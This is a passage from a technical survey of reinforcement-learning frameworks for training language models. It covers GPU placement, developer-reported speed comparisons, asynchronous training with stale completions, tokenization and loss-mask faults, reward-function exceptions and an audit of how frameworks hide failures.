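DeepSpeed-Chat is fully colocated, with all four PPO models on every GPU. Its "hybrid engine" keeps one copy of the policy and switches it between training and generation. For training, ZeRO divides the weights among all GPUs. Before generation, the engine gathers them, rearranges them for tensor parallelism and loads faster inference code. Afterwards it frees the working memory and returns to the ZeRO arrangement. This avoids a permanent second copy, but switching is slow for large models. When OpenRLHF's developers timed it for a 70-billion-parameter policy on 32 A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market), switching took 1,158 of 10,407 seconds (11%). Users need only a short training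 loop, but the engine supports only certain model architectures, and OpenRLHF's developers had to fix bugs in it before it would run Llama 2.

OpenRLHF started with the opposite arrangement, giving each of PPO's four models and vLLM its own GPUs. After every update, the trainer sends the new weights to vLLM through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The framework has to store the policy twice and send 140 GB per update for a 70-billion-parameter model. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this transfer can take up to 36.4% of a step. The 2024 version of *OpenRLHF* reports only 112 of 4,489 seconds, or 2.5%. That run kept the optimizer statistics in CPU memory, which slowed the other work and so reduced the transfer's share, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

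The larger drawback of OpenRLHF's original layout is that the GPUs assigned to training and scoring sit idle while vLLM generates. But the code is easier to adapt. It uses vLLM and Hugging Face models largely unmodified, so it can support a new architecture soon after those libraries do. OpenRLHF has since added a colocated mode.

NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner, the predecessor of NeMo-RL, puts the policy and the reference model on one group of GPUs and the critic and the reward model on another. Within each group, it moves one model's weights to the CPU while the other model is in use. For generation, NeMo-Aligner compiles the policy into an engine for TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference library. The engine holds a second copy of the weights and stays in GPU memory during training, so the trainer makes room by discarding activations and recomputing them. After each update, NeMo-Aligner overwrites the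 engine's weights in place because recompiling would take much longer.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, measured what each part contributes by removing them one at a time. They used 96 H100s and a 70-billion-parameter policy and critic:

| Setup | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 53.7 |
| Policy and critic servers wait for each other | 82.8 |
| Recompile the engine instead of overwriting its weights | 169.0 |
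| Keep pipeline parallelism during generation | 207.6 |
| Generate without TensorRT-LLM | 372.2 |

Overwriting the weights took about 3 seconds per step. But the system is hard to modify because its several server programs have to exchange data at the right moments, and both TensorRT-LLM and Megatron have to support the model.

### HybridFlow's controller and resharding

ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong designed HybridFlow, which became veRL, to make RLHF systems easier to change. In earlier frameworks, each GPU runs its own copy of a program that mixes computation with commands to send or receive data. If researchers add a model or change the critic's inputs, they also have to change the other models' programs. A single controlling process would be easier to program, but too slow if it had to issue every operation on every GPU.

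HybridFlow uses one controller to order the steps, while processes on the GPUs do the work within each step. The controller calls functions such as "generate completions", "compute values" and "update policy", and each function includes rules for dividing its input among the GPUs and collecting its output. The main loop for PPO takes eight lines. Safe-RLHF, a variant that adds a second scoring model for harmful answers, needs five more. The complexity has moved into the library, which initially had about 12,000 lines of code. By OpenRLHF's count in 2025, veRL had 32,325 lines, TRL 19,071 and OpenRLHF 8,523.

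For generation, HybridFlow reuses the trainer's GPUs but regroups them so that they exchange less data. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of the model for training, and each should hold half for generation. HybridFlow gives the first half to GPUs 1 and 2 and the second half to GPUs 3 and 4, so each GPU already has half of what it needs and fetches only one quarter from its neighbour. The obvious grouping would instead give the first half to GPUs 1 and 3 and the second half to GPUs 2 and 4. GPU 2 would then have to fetch both quarters three and four, and store them alongside quarter two, which it must keep for training.

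In general, if $M$ is the size of the model, $k$ the number of pieces for training and $k_g$ the number for generation, each GPU receives

$$M\left(\frac{1}{k_g} - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

DeepSpeed-Chat's engine instead gathers the whole model on every GPU, so each of $N$ GPUs receives $M(1 - 1/N)$, where $M$ is the model's size. For a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, split into eight pieces for training and two for generation, each GPU receives 5.3 GB with HybridFlow and 13.1 GB with DeepSpeed-Chat. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, using two pieces instead of eight for generation cut generation time by 60.3%. Splitting the model into even fewer pieces didn't help, because the weights then left less memory for the completions in progress.

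### TRL's two modes and the choice of placement

TRL offers a simpler version of both placements. In colocated mode, vLLM and the trainer share each GPU and take turns running. Moving the weights takes little time because they stay on the GPU, but both programs have to fit in its memory. In server mode, vLLM runs as a separate process on its own GPUs. The trainer sends it prompts over HTTP, waits for all the completions, computes the update and waits again while the new weights transfer. This makes memory easier to manage but requires more GPUs. As of March 2026, TRL's GRPO trainer ran generation, training and weight transfer in sequence in both modes. Users can reduce the waiting by training several times on the same batch.

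Sheng and colleagues tested placements for PPO's four models on up to 128 A100s. With 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all four on the same GPUs was fastest. On larger clusters, separating them was sometimes better. For a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, the best arrangement gave the policy 64, the critic 32, and the reward and reference models 16 each. If all four models had shared all 128 GPUs, each GPU's share of the fixed batch would have been too small for it to work efficiently.

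These results apply less to GRPO with verifiable rewards, which has no critic or reward model to place. The main choice there is whether the trainer and the rollout engine share GPUs (colocation) or use separate ones (disaggregation). Colocation is the natural choice when GPUs are scarce, because disaggregation leaves one set idle unless generation and training overlap. *RolloutPipe* (2026) points out that in slime's synchronous disaggregated mode, the training GPUs wait through the entire generation phase. Disaggregation becomes attractive mainly when the framework generates the next batch during training.

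The two placements are also becoming less distinct. *DynaResize* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) moves GPUs between generation and training during a run, and reports finishing 33% sooner than with the best fixed division. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) runs the trainer and the rollout engine on each GPU at the same time, because generation mostly uses memory bandwidth and training mostly uses computing power. To fit both on the GPU, it keeps the optimizer statistics in CPU memory and brings the policy's weights to the trainer layer by layer. The measured gain over taking turns was 10–26%, which suggests that competition for the GPU uses up much of the possible benefit.

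### Which framework is fastest

Nearly every published speed comparison comes from the developers of the framework that won it.

| Winner, tested by its developers | Compared with | Models and GPUs | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat, 2023 | Colossal-AI | OPT models; 8 A100s | 6–19× |
| OpenRLHF, 2024 | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned by OpenRLHF's developers | Llama 2, 7B–70B; 16–32 A800s | 1.8–2.5× |
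| HybridFlow, 2024 | DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | Llama, 7B–70B; 8–128 A100s | 3.67× on average, up to 7.84× |
| HybridFlow, 2024 | OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | same | 3.25× on average, up to 5.93× |
| HybridFlow, 2024 | NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | same | 12.52× on average, up to 20.57× |
| OpenRLHF 0.8.5, 2025 | veRL 0.4.0 | distilled Qwen, 1.5B–14B; 8 H200s | 1.22–1.68× |

Shen and colleagues compared NeMo-Aligner only with itself. Their 6.93× speed-up compares the last row of their test above with the first. They also found that quadrupling the number of H100s from 192 to 768 made each step 3.35 times as fast.

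HybridFlow's largest advantage is over a now-obsolete version of NeMo-Aligner that had no key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them for each new one. The newer NeMo-Aligner uses the TensorRT-LLM engine, which has this cache, so a comparison with it would probably have been much closer. Sheng and colleagues also made every completion exactly 1,024 tokens long, because some of the other frameworks couldn't efficiently replace finished completions with new ones. This was fair to those frameworks, but it eliminated the wait for the longest completion, a problem that matters most when training reasoning models.

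OpenRLHF's 2025 figures also have problems. Its developers report speed-ups of 1.22×, 1.42× and 1.68× for three model sizes, each described as the geometric mean over four completion lengths, but the step times in the same table work out to about 1.15×, 1.18× and 1.39×. OpenRLHF was still faster in all twelve tests, though by less than 3% for the 7-billion-parameter model with 8,000-token completions. The developers also report that OpenRLHF is 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, which took 855.09 seconds. Their 2024 figures include exactly the same time for DeepSpeed-Chat, so they seem to have compared a newer OpenRLHF with an old measurement.

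Later work can also rely on old ratios. *AsyncFlow* (2025), which introduces another training framework, compares its speed with veRL's but leaves out OpenRLHF. It justifies the omission by citing veRL's "established" 3.25× advantage, although that figure comes from a comparison with OpenRLHF 0.2.5.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) provides the closest thing to an independent benchmark. The team was choosing a framework for content moderation and compared veRL and TRL using a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from the Qwen2.5 family. On GSM8K, veRL processed 1,500 tokens per second on each GPU and TRL processed 730. On one of the team's own tasks, veRL processed 4,600 and TRL 1,854. OpenRLHF's developers also found TRL slower than their own library, by a factor of 3.1 on GSM8K, so there is reasonable evidence that TRL was the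 slowest of the three in 2025. OpenRLHF and veRL do not seem to have been compared independently, and their developers' own results contradict each other.

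## Training while generation continues

An asynchronous framework avoids much of the wait for each batch's longest completion by generating new completions while the trainer works on earlier ones. The drawback is that the trainer learns from stale completions, which an older version of the policy generated.

Suppose a team uses 12 GPUs for generation and 4 for training. Generating a batch takes 6 minutes, training on it takes 4, and sending the weights takes no time. In the timeline below, w0 stands for the starting weights, w1 for the weights after one update, and dots for idle time.

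```
minute          0                   10                  20                  30

SYNCHRONOUS
rollout GPUs    [gen 1: w0 ]........[gen 2: w1 ]........[gen 3: w2 ]........
training GPUs   ............[train1]............[train2]............[train3]

ONE STEP AHEAD
rollout GPUs    [gen 1: w0 ][gen 2: w0 ][gen 3: w1 ][gen 4: w2 ][gen 5: w3 ]
training GPUs   ............[train1]....[train2]....[train3]....[train4]....
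```

After the first batch, the synchronous loop takes 10 minutes per batch and the one-step-ahead loop takes 6. From the second batch on, the one-step-ahead loop trains on data generated with weights that are one update behind. For example, the rollout engine generates batch 3 with w1, but the trainer uses it to update w2.

A colocated framework could use all 16 GPUs for both phases, but generation time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of GPUs. If both phases scaled that well, the framework would need 4.5 minutes for generation and 1 for training, which is slightly faster than the one-step-ahead loop. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model's throughput on an H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous completions, up to about 128. Spreading a batch over twice as many GPUs, with 32 completions on each instead of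 64, therefore saves little time, and it doesn't shorten the longest completion.

The one-step-ahead loop still waits for the longest completion in every batch. A fully asynchronous loop removes this wait too. When a completion finishes, the rollout engine puts it in a buffer and starts a new one. The trainer takes a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough completions, updates the weights, and sends them to the rollout engine.

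### Design choices in 16 libraries

The 16 libraries in Hugging Face's March 2026 survey differ first in how much data they let accumulate. Verifiers-rl and OAT stay one batch ahead, as in the timeline. Nine libraries, including veRL, NeMo-RL, SkyRL and AReaL, use a limited queue that can hold several batches. PipelineRL and Atropos use an unlimited stream, and slime offers both one-batch and unlimited modes. For TRL's planned asynchronous trainer, Hugging Face chose a limited queue in which every token carries the version number of the policy that generated it.

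Most of the libraries send weights through NCCL, which Hugging Face estimates takes roughly 100–500 milliseconds for a model of about 7 billion parameters. Larger models take longer, and one specialized transfer system needs 16–17 seconds to update the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 256 GPUs. With LoRA, the trainer can send only the small added matrices. Atropos uses the slowest method, saving the weights to disk and restarting vLLM.

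How a library handles unfinished completions when new weights arrive may matter more than the weight transfer itself. Seven of the 16 libraries had no way to handle them, so they updated the rollout engine only between batches. By default, open-instruct starts no new completions and waits for the running ones to finish, which can take minutes if one is long. SkyRL stops the running completions and resubmits the text so far, while veRL saves the tokens and their log-probabilities before resuming. PipelineRL continues the same completions with the new weights.

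Libraries handle staleness in three ways, which they can combine:

| Approach | How it works | Drawback | Libraries, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop old samples | Discard completions from policy versions that are too old | Wastes the time spent generating them | NeMo-RL, PipelineRL, TorchForge, PRIME-RL |
| Bound the queue | Stop starting completions when too many are waiting | Rollout GPUs may have to pause | AReaL, SkyRL, Atropos, Tunix, verifiers-rl, open-instruct, PRIME-RL |
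| Reweight | Multiply each token's contribution by its importance ratio | Makes the gradient noisier | veRL, slime, ROLL, OAT, MILES, PRIME-RL; optional in AReaL and open-instruct |

The remaining library, ART, trains synchronously. With reweighting, a token that had probability 0.10 when the rollout engine generated it and has 0.15 now gets a weight of 1.5. Libraries usually cap the weight so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. They also use a similar capped ratio to correct for a separate problem, numerical differences between the rollout engine and the trainer. The table simplifies somewhat, since Piché and colleagues also reweighted tokens in their experiments, with a cap of 5. Dropping old samples probably affects long completions most, because they have had the most time to become stale.

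### AReaL and decoupled PPO

AReaL, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, limits staleness by controlling when the rollout engine may start new completions. In the rule that Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give in *AReaL*, $B$ is the number of completions in a training batch, $i$ the number of updates so far, and $K$ the maximum staleness. The number $N$ of completions started since the beginning of the run must satisfy

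$$N \le (i + K + 1)\,B$$

With $B = 512$ and $K = 4$, the rollout engine may start 2,560 completions before the first update and another 512 after each update. With $K = 0$, it may start only the completions for the next update, which makes the system synchronous. The trainer takes the oldest completions first and uses each only once.

When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts the running completions, recomputes the key-value cache with the new weights and continues each one from where it stopped. In tests on four 8-GPU machines, this raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with waiting for the longest completion. Hugging Face's survey describes AReaL as letting running completions finish, so the library may have changed after the AReaL paper.

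Stale data cause a problem for PPO because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has two jobs in its objective. Dividing by its probabilities corrects for the fact that the current policy did not generate the text, and clipping keeps the new policy close to it. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is several updates old, clipping holds the policy near an outdated and probably worse version of itself. The decoupled PPO objective, which Fu and colleagues took from earlier work on reinforcement learning in games, uses a different policy for each job:

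$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\big(u_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(u_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Each $\pi$ is the probability that a policy gives to token $t$, given the preceding text. The behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ generated the token, and the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the reference point for clipping. AReaL uses the policy from just before the current training step as $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, so the trainer has to compute that policy's token probabilities when the batch arrives.

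If a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15 since it was generated, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, ordinary PPO sets the limits at 0.08 and 0.12. If the token has a positive advantage, it has no effect on the update because its probability is already past the upper limit. If the advantage is negative, the objective can reward lowering its probability to 0.08. Decoupled PPO sets the limits at 0.12 and 0.18 and gives the token a weight of 1.5. When the trainer makes only one update per batch, $u_t$ is 1 and only this weight has any effect.

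Fu and colleagues tested both objectives on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model over 250 training steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH 500, a set of easier problems.

| Maximum staleness | AIME, ordinary PPO | AIME, decoupled | MATH 500, ordinary PPO | MATH 500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
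| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Each setting had only one run, and ordinary PPO did far worse with a staleness limit of 4 than with 8 or 16, so individual scores are unreliable. The overall pattern is clearer. With decoupled PPO, allowing a staleness of up to 8 lowered AIME scores by about one point at most, but removing the limit lowered them by five points. The drop was barely visible on MATH 500, so a team that tested only on easier problems could miss it.

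With a limit of 8 for mathematics and 4 for code, AReaL was faster than synchronous training and about as accurate. The 1.5-billion-parameter model took 14.8 hours on 128 GPUs, compared with an estimated 33.6 hours for veRL, a speed-up of 2.3×. A 32-billion-parameter model took 31.1 hours instead of 46.4 on 384 GPUs, a speed-up of 1.5×. The 2.77× speed-up in Fu and colleagues' abstract matches the comparison with AReaL's own synchronous mode, which was slower than veRL.

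### PipelineRL's weight changes between tokens

PipelineRL sends new weights to the rollout engine after every training update, without waiting for completions to finish. vLLM pauses between two tokens, receives the weights and continues generating. If a completion takes eight minutes and the trainer makes an update every minute, the weights that produced the first token are about eight updates old when the completion ends, while those that produced the last token are almost current.

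Piché and colleagues compare this with a conventional way to use many GPUs efficiently, which is to generate enough completions for several updates and then train on them in turn. The first update uses fresh data, but each later one uses older data. In PipelineRL, every batch contains a similar mixture of old and new tokens.

Unlike AReaL, PipelineRL keeps the key-value cache from the old weights, so new tokens depend partly on outdated intermediate results. To see how much this matters, Piché and colleagues saved a 7-billion-parameter model after each update and switched through the saved versions while generating text. With a maximum lag of 32 updates, the distribution of this mixed text stayed close to the newest policy's. Text generated entirely by an older version diverged more as the lag grew. Recomputing the cache helped only slightly.

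Piché and colleagues then trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 17,000 mathematics problems with 128 H100s, 80 for training and 48 for generation. PipelineRL reached the same reward in about half the time of a conventional loop with 32 updates per round of generation. That setting made the conventional loop run faster, but it eventually learned more slowly and less steadily than with 8 or 16 updates, and with 64 updates training diverged. The factor of two is uncertain because they simulated the conventional loop inside PipelineRL and estimated its speed from measurements on fewer GPUs, rather than running a conventional framework on all 128.

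They also measured how far the data had drifted from the current policy, using the effective sample size (ESS):

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\right)^2}{n \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j^2}$$

Here $w_j$ is the importance ratio of sample $j$, and $n$ is the number of samples. If all ratios are 1, the ESS is 1. If four samples have ratios of 5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 0.31, so the four samples together are worth little more than one fresh sample. Some tokens in the PipelineRL run were more than 50,000 completions behind, or about 49 updates, yet the ESS was similar to that of the conventional loop with only 8 updates per round. The age of the oldest token can therefore greatly overstate how stale the data are.

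PipelineRL helps less when all completions have about the same length, or on a small cluster, where each GPU already has enough completions to work efficiently.

### How much staleness training tolerates

Early evidence came from RLHF with a reward model. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several algorithms and found that online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to newly generated completions, was the most robust to data from earlier versions of the policy. Larger policies were also more robust to such data. Asynchronous training of Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions was 40% faster than training with a synchronous loop and reached the same final performance. However, further attempts to save computing time made the results worse.

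A limit on staleness is set in updates, but how far the policy moves in each update depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the fixed number of updates between weight transfers to the rollout engine. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without any correction for staleness. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between transfers. If the highest stable rate is $10^{-6}$ with new weights every 8 updates, it should be about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with new weights every 16.

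Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate may therefore only delay a collapse from update 300 to update 600, and a short test would make the problem look solved when it wasn't. Experiments with Qwen3-8B, all with new weights every 16 updates, showed the same relationship. The exact thresholds depend on the model and the setup, and they may not apply to a framework that reweights stale tokens.

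Reweighting is less reliable when data are very stale, because it gives a few completions enormous weights, which makes the gradient noisy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling ESS reliably predicts this noise. Their method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the ESS falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce the noise. They report stable training on data up to 128 updates old.

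A model can train stably and still learn less. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, never updated the rollout engine during a 40-step run, so by the end the data were 40 updates old. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% with fresh data, but fell to 0.2% with stale data and no correction. Importance sampling alone reached 20.9%, and the best correction reached 32.0%, a gain about 60% as large as the one from fresh data. The model was tiny and the test had only 64 problems, but the gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

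Li and colleagues also tried sending new weights whenever the ESS fell below one half, instead of after a fixed number of updates. With Qwen3-1.7B, this prevented collapses that clipping alone did not.

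## From text to tokens, masks and rewards

Stale completions come from an earlier version of the policy, but a trainer can also learn from tokens that no version of the policy generated, or from a reward unrelated to the answer. These last two faults arise in the code that turns a conversation into a training batch, and most don't stop the run.

### The template and the start token

Suppose a user asks "What's 2+2?" and the model answers "4." A chat template, a small program distributed with the model, joins the messages into one string and adds markers for the start and end of each turn. The tokenizer then converts the string to a list of integers called token ids. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) comes to 40 tokens. The model generates three of them: "4", the full stop and the end-of-turn marker. The first 21 belong to a default system message,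 which the template adds because the user didn't write one.

Some models, including Llama 3, use a special start token before the text. Their templates write it into the string, but their tokenizers also add one by default, so code that applies the template and then tokenizes the result produces two. Training still runs normally, but on input that was rare or absent in the model's earlier training. If only the trainer doubles the token, the trainer and the rollout engine also compute probabilities for slightly different texts. When the token is doubled, the first two token ids are identical, which makes the fault easy to spot. The fix is to turn off the tokenizer's automatic additions (`add_special_tokens=False`) whenever the template has already supplied them. Qwen2.5 doesn't use a start token, so code that works with Qwen2.5 can still have this fault with Llama.

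### Masks and the end token

Completions have different lengths, so frameworks often fill the shorter ones with padding tokens. An attention mask tells the model to ignore the padding. A loss mask marks the tokens to learn from, which should be exactly those the policy generated. For the example above, the masks are:

| | Prompt (36 tokens) | "4" | "." | End of turn | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
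| Attention mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct loss mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty loss mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty mask typically appears when a tokenizer has no padding token and the developer uses the end-of-text token instead. If the code then masks every token with that id, it also masks the real end of the answer. As a result, the model never learns to stop in supervised fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning the reward has no direct effect on the decision to stop. The loss looks normal, but completions tend to get longer and more of them reach the length limit. Developers can prevent this by using a separate padding token or by building the mask from the length of each completion instead of from token ids.

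Masks are harder to build when the model uses tools, because its own tokens alternate with tool results that it should not learn to imitate. Hugging Face tokenizers can return a mask of the model's tokens, but only if the chat template marks them, and few templates do, according to jybsuper's *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*. TRL therefore uses patched templates for some models when a GRPO run uses tools, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes.

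jybsuper, who rewrote this part of veRL, explains that the framework originally tokenized each piece of a conversation separately, so that it knew where each piece began and ended. But token ids can depend on the neighbouring text. One tool result took 20 tokens when tokenized as a whole and 22 in pieces, because the tokenizer merges two adjacent line breaks into one token.

### Tokenizing the same text twice

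To detect a tool call, the framework has to convert the rollout engine's token ids to text. The obvious design, storing the conversation as text and tokenizing it again for the trainer, can change the ids because different token sequences can produce the same text. In Hugging Face's example, the policy generates "hello" as "he" and "llo", but the tokenizer encodes it as a single token. Parsing a tool call and writing it out again can also change the spacing or the order of the arguments.

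Suppose the policy gave "he" a probability of 0.02 and would give the single token "hello" 0.60. If the trainer divides the probability of "hello" by the stored probability of "he", the importance ratio is 30 instead of 1. PPO's clipping removes the gradient if the advantage is positive. If the advantage is negative, the clipped objective doesn't limit how large the ratio can be, so the token has 30 times its normal weight. This could explain the occasional loss spikes that Hugging Face describes. The run may eventually crash because the number of tokens doesn't match the number of stored probabilities.

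If a trainer recomputes the old probabilities from the new tokens, the ratio is 1, which makes the fault harder to see, but the update still changes the probability of a token the policy didn't choose. *AT²PO* (2026), a paper on training agents, attributes a training problem in existing code mainly to this kind of retokenization.

### Qwen3's empty think tags

Reasoning models write their reasoning between a pair of think tags. If an assistant message has no reasoning, Qwen3's template adds an empty pair, but only when the message is the last one from the assistant. Once a tool result follows, the template omits the tags. The same message can therefore have different token ids depending on when the framework applies the template.

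Issue 2165 in veRL's public tracker documents a mismatch between rollout and training tokens in GRPO training with Qwen3-4B. The trainer's tokenizer inserted empty think tags into assistant turns that the rollout engine had generated without them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that this shifted the loss mask by tens of tokens in conversations of about 40,000 tokens. Six users independently reproduced the fault, and discussions on Qwen's project pages confirmed it.

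For example, if an answer occupies positions 1,001 to 1,050 in the rollout and the trainer's template inserts 40 tokens before it, the answer moves to 1,041 to 1,090 while the mask still covers 1,001 to 1,050. The model then trains on 40 tokens of other text and only the first 10 tokens of the answer, and the mask misses the end-of-turn marker. In a short test with one extra pair of tags, the shift would be only a few tokens and easy to overlook.

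To avoid differences between turns in long conversations, veRL tokenized each new message after a short, fixed conversation. This made every assistant message the last one, so Qwen3's template could add empty tags to each. That is probably why veRL accumulated so many extra tokens.

veRL has a check for such faults. It originally compared the two ways of tokenizing at the end of each rollout and warned the user if they differed. As of November 2026, veRL's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a stricter version, which replays a few fixed conversations before the first rollout. By default, it stops the run if the boundaries between turns don't match the template. Even a missing line break after the end-of-turn marker counts, because it would otherwise change the training data without causing an error.

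The check allows differences within earlier turns, some of which are deliberate. The templates for Qwen's reasoning models Qwen3 and QwQ-32B remove old reasoning to save space. veRL keeps this reasoning by default during both rollout and training, so the model has more context in training than it will have in normal use. Users can choose the shorter version for rollouts. veRL's maintainers say they are still evaluating how much the difference matters.

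### Passing token ids instead of text

The more general remedy, which developers call token-in, token-out, is never to tokenize text that the model generated. The rollout engine returns token ids, and the framework adds them to a running list. It also converts the ids to text to look for tool calls, but this text never goes into the training batch. As the list grows, the framework marks the policy's tokens with 1 and everything else with 0, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the mask later.

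Rollout engines often run behind an interface that accepts and returns only text. In October 2025, vLLM added the option `return_token_ids`, which returns the exact token ids of the prompt and the response (vLLM, *No More Retokenization Drift*). *ProRL Agent* (2026) also sends token ids to the rollout engine, so earlier turns keep their original tokens when the model continues.

Tool results still need a template and a tokenizer. To get their token ids, the framework can process a dummy conversation with and without the tool result and take the extra tokens. This works only if adding a tool result leaves all earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families, and 18 passed. Qwen3 failed because of its empty think tags, but changing one line of its template fixed the problem.

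Saving each answer's token ids isn't enough if the agent software sends text back to the model at every turn, because the rollout engine may tokenize an earlier answer differently before it generates the next one. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that if the trainer puts the original ids back, it computes the next answer's probability after a prompt that the model never received.

Agents that summarize old turns to save space create a similar problem. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last summary as the prompt and training only on what follows. This keeps the calculation correct, but it may leave only a few hundred tokens to learn from out of tens of thousands.

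### Truncation and failed rewards

A completion that reaches the length limit usually stops before the final answer. The answer checker finds no answer and returns 0, so training makes the whole completion less likely, even if the reasoning was correct up to that point. A rising share of truncated completions can therefore look like a fall in ability.

TRL can exclude truncated completions from the loss instead, but that can leave nothing to learn from. *Lesson*, a set of anonymous notes, describes a GRPO run with Qwen3.5, whose template turns on reasoning by default. Every completion reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, so TRL masked them all and the gradient was zero, but the job kept running. This is only one person's account, but the failure was easy to see in the log, which showed a truncated share of 1.0 and a reward and gradient norm of 0.

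A reward of 0 can also mean that the checker couldn't read a correct answer, perhaps because the model wrote a fraction where the checker expected a decimal, or that the checker itself crashed. In GRPO, one such error affects the whole group. Suppose completions A, B and D are correct and C is wrong, but the checker raises an exception on D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
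| Advantages | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| Rewards with the exception recorded as 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantages | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Advantages with D left out | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 | – |

The exception changes all four advantages, and training now discourages D as strongly as C. If all four answers had been correct, every advantage should have been 0, but an exception on D would give it −1.73 and the others 0.58. The group's entire training signal would then come from the exception.

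Masters and colleagues found several versions of this error in code from April 2026. Verifiers, the library for training agents, recorded exceptions as 0 and included them in the group average. One of veRL's reward components did the same with timeouts. When its code sandbox failed, Open-R1, Hugging Face's reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, scored every program in the batch 0 and only printed a message. TRL ignored missing scores when it added up the results of several reward functions, so if there was only one function and its score was missing, the total was 0.

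These errors and wrong answers look the same in the average reward, so a framework needs to count exceptions, unreadable answers and truncated completions separately. If the reward stays at 0, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends first checking how much rewards vary within each group, then checking the code that extracts answers and any reward for correct formatting. Reading a few completions also helps. Masters and colleagues cite a veRL issue in which the rollouts were empty strings and training continued.

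### The Rollout Cards audit

These examples come from an audit that Masters and colleagues published in May 2026. They inspected 50 repositories, including 15 reinforcement-learning frameworks, and looked for seven ways in which software can hide failures:

1. It records an exception in the reward function as 0.
2. It discards a whole group of rollouts because their rewards are all the same.
3. It saves results only after a normal exit, so interrupted tasks disappear.
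4. It averages only the results that reached the scoring stage.
5. It deletes an entire multi-turn rollout, including the completed turns, after an error in a later turn.
6. It assigns a fixed score when it can't read the reply of a language model acting as judge.
7. It builds a supervised training set from the rollouts that a flawed scorer marked as correct.

Each repository received a score from 0 to 3, where 3 is the worst:

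| Score | Meaning | All entries | Reinforcement-learning frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports all failures beside the results | 0 | none |
| 1 | Logs failures but leaves them out of the average without counting them | 9 | none |
| 2 | Hides failures in a way readers can't detect from the published results | 31 | TRL, veRL, OpenRLHF, slime, rLLM, ART, Agent-R1, RAGEN, MARTI, MATPO, RL-Factory, Open-R1 |
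| 3 | Lets hidden failures change the main reported number | 11 | Verifiers, Trinity-RFT, ms-swift |

The entries total 51 because one evaluation library has two scores. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by hand and did not include NeMo-RL or AReaL.

The audit measures how the frameworks report failures, not how well they train models. Masters and colleagues read the code but didn't measure how often the failures occur in training runs. The same score can also cover very different behaviour. For example, slime received a 2 for discarding surplus rollouts and groups with equal rewards. Discarding equal-reward groups is often deliberate, because they contribute nothing to GRPO's reward gradient. veRL also received a 2, partly for recording timeouts as 0, which can train the policy to avoid a correct answer.

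## PPO details and the KL penalty

A PPO run can fail because of how the framework scales rewards, initializes the critic or computes the KL penalty, even when the tokens, masks and rewards are correct. Papers often omit these details. People outside OpenAI learned many of them by studying the code from its early experiments and trying to reproduce the results.

### Reproducing OpenAI's early results

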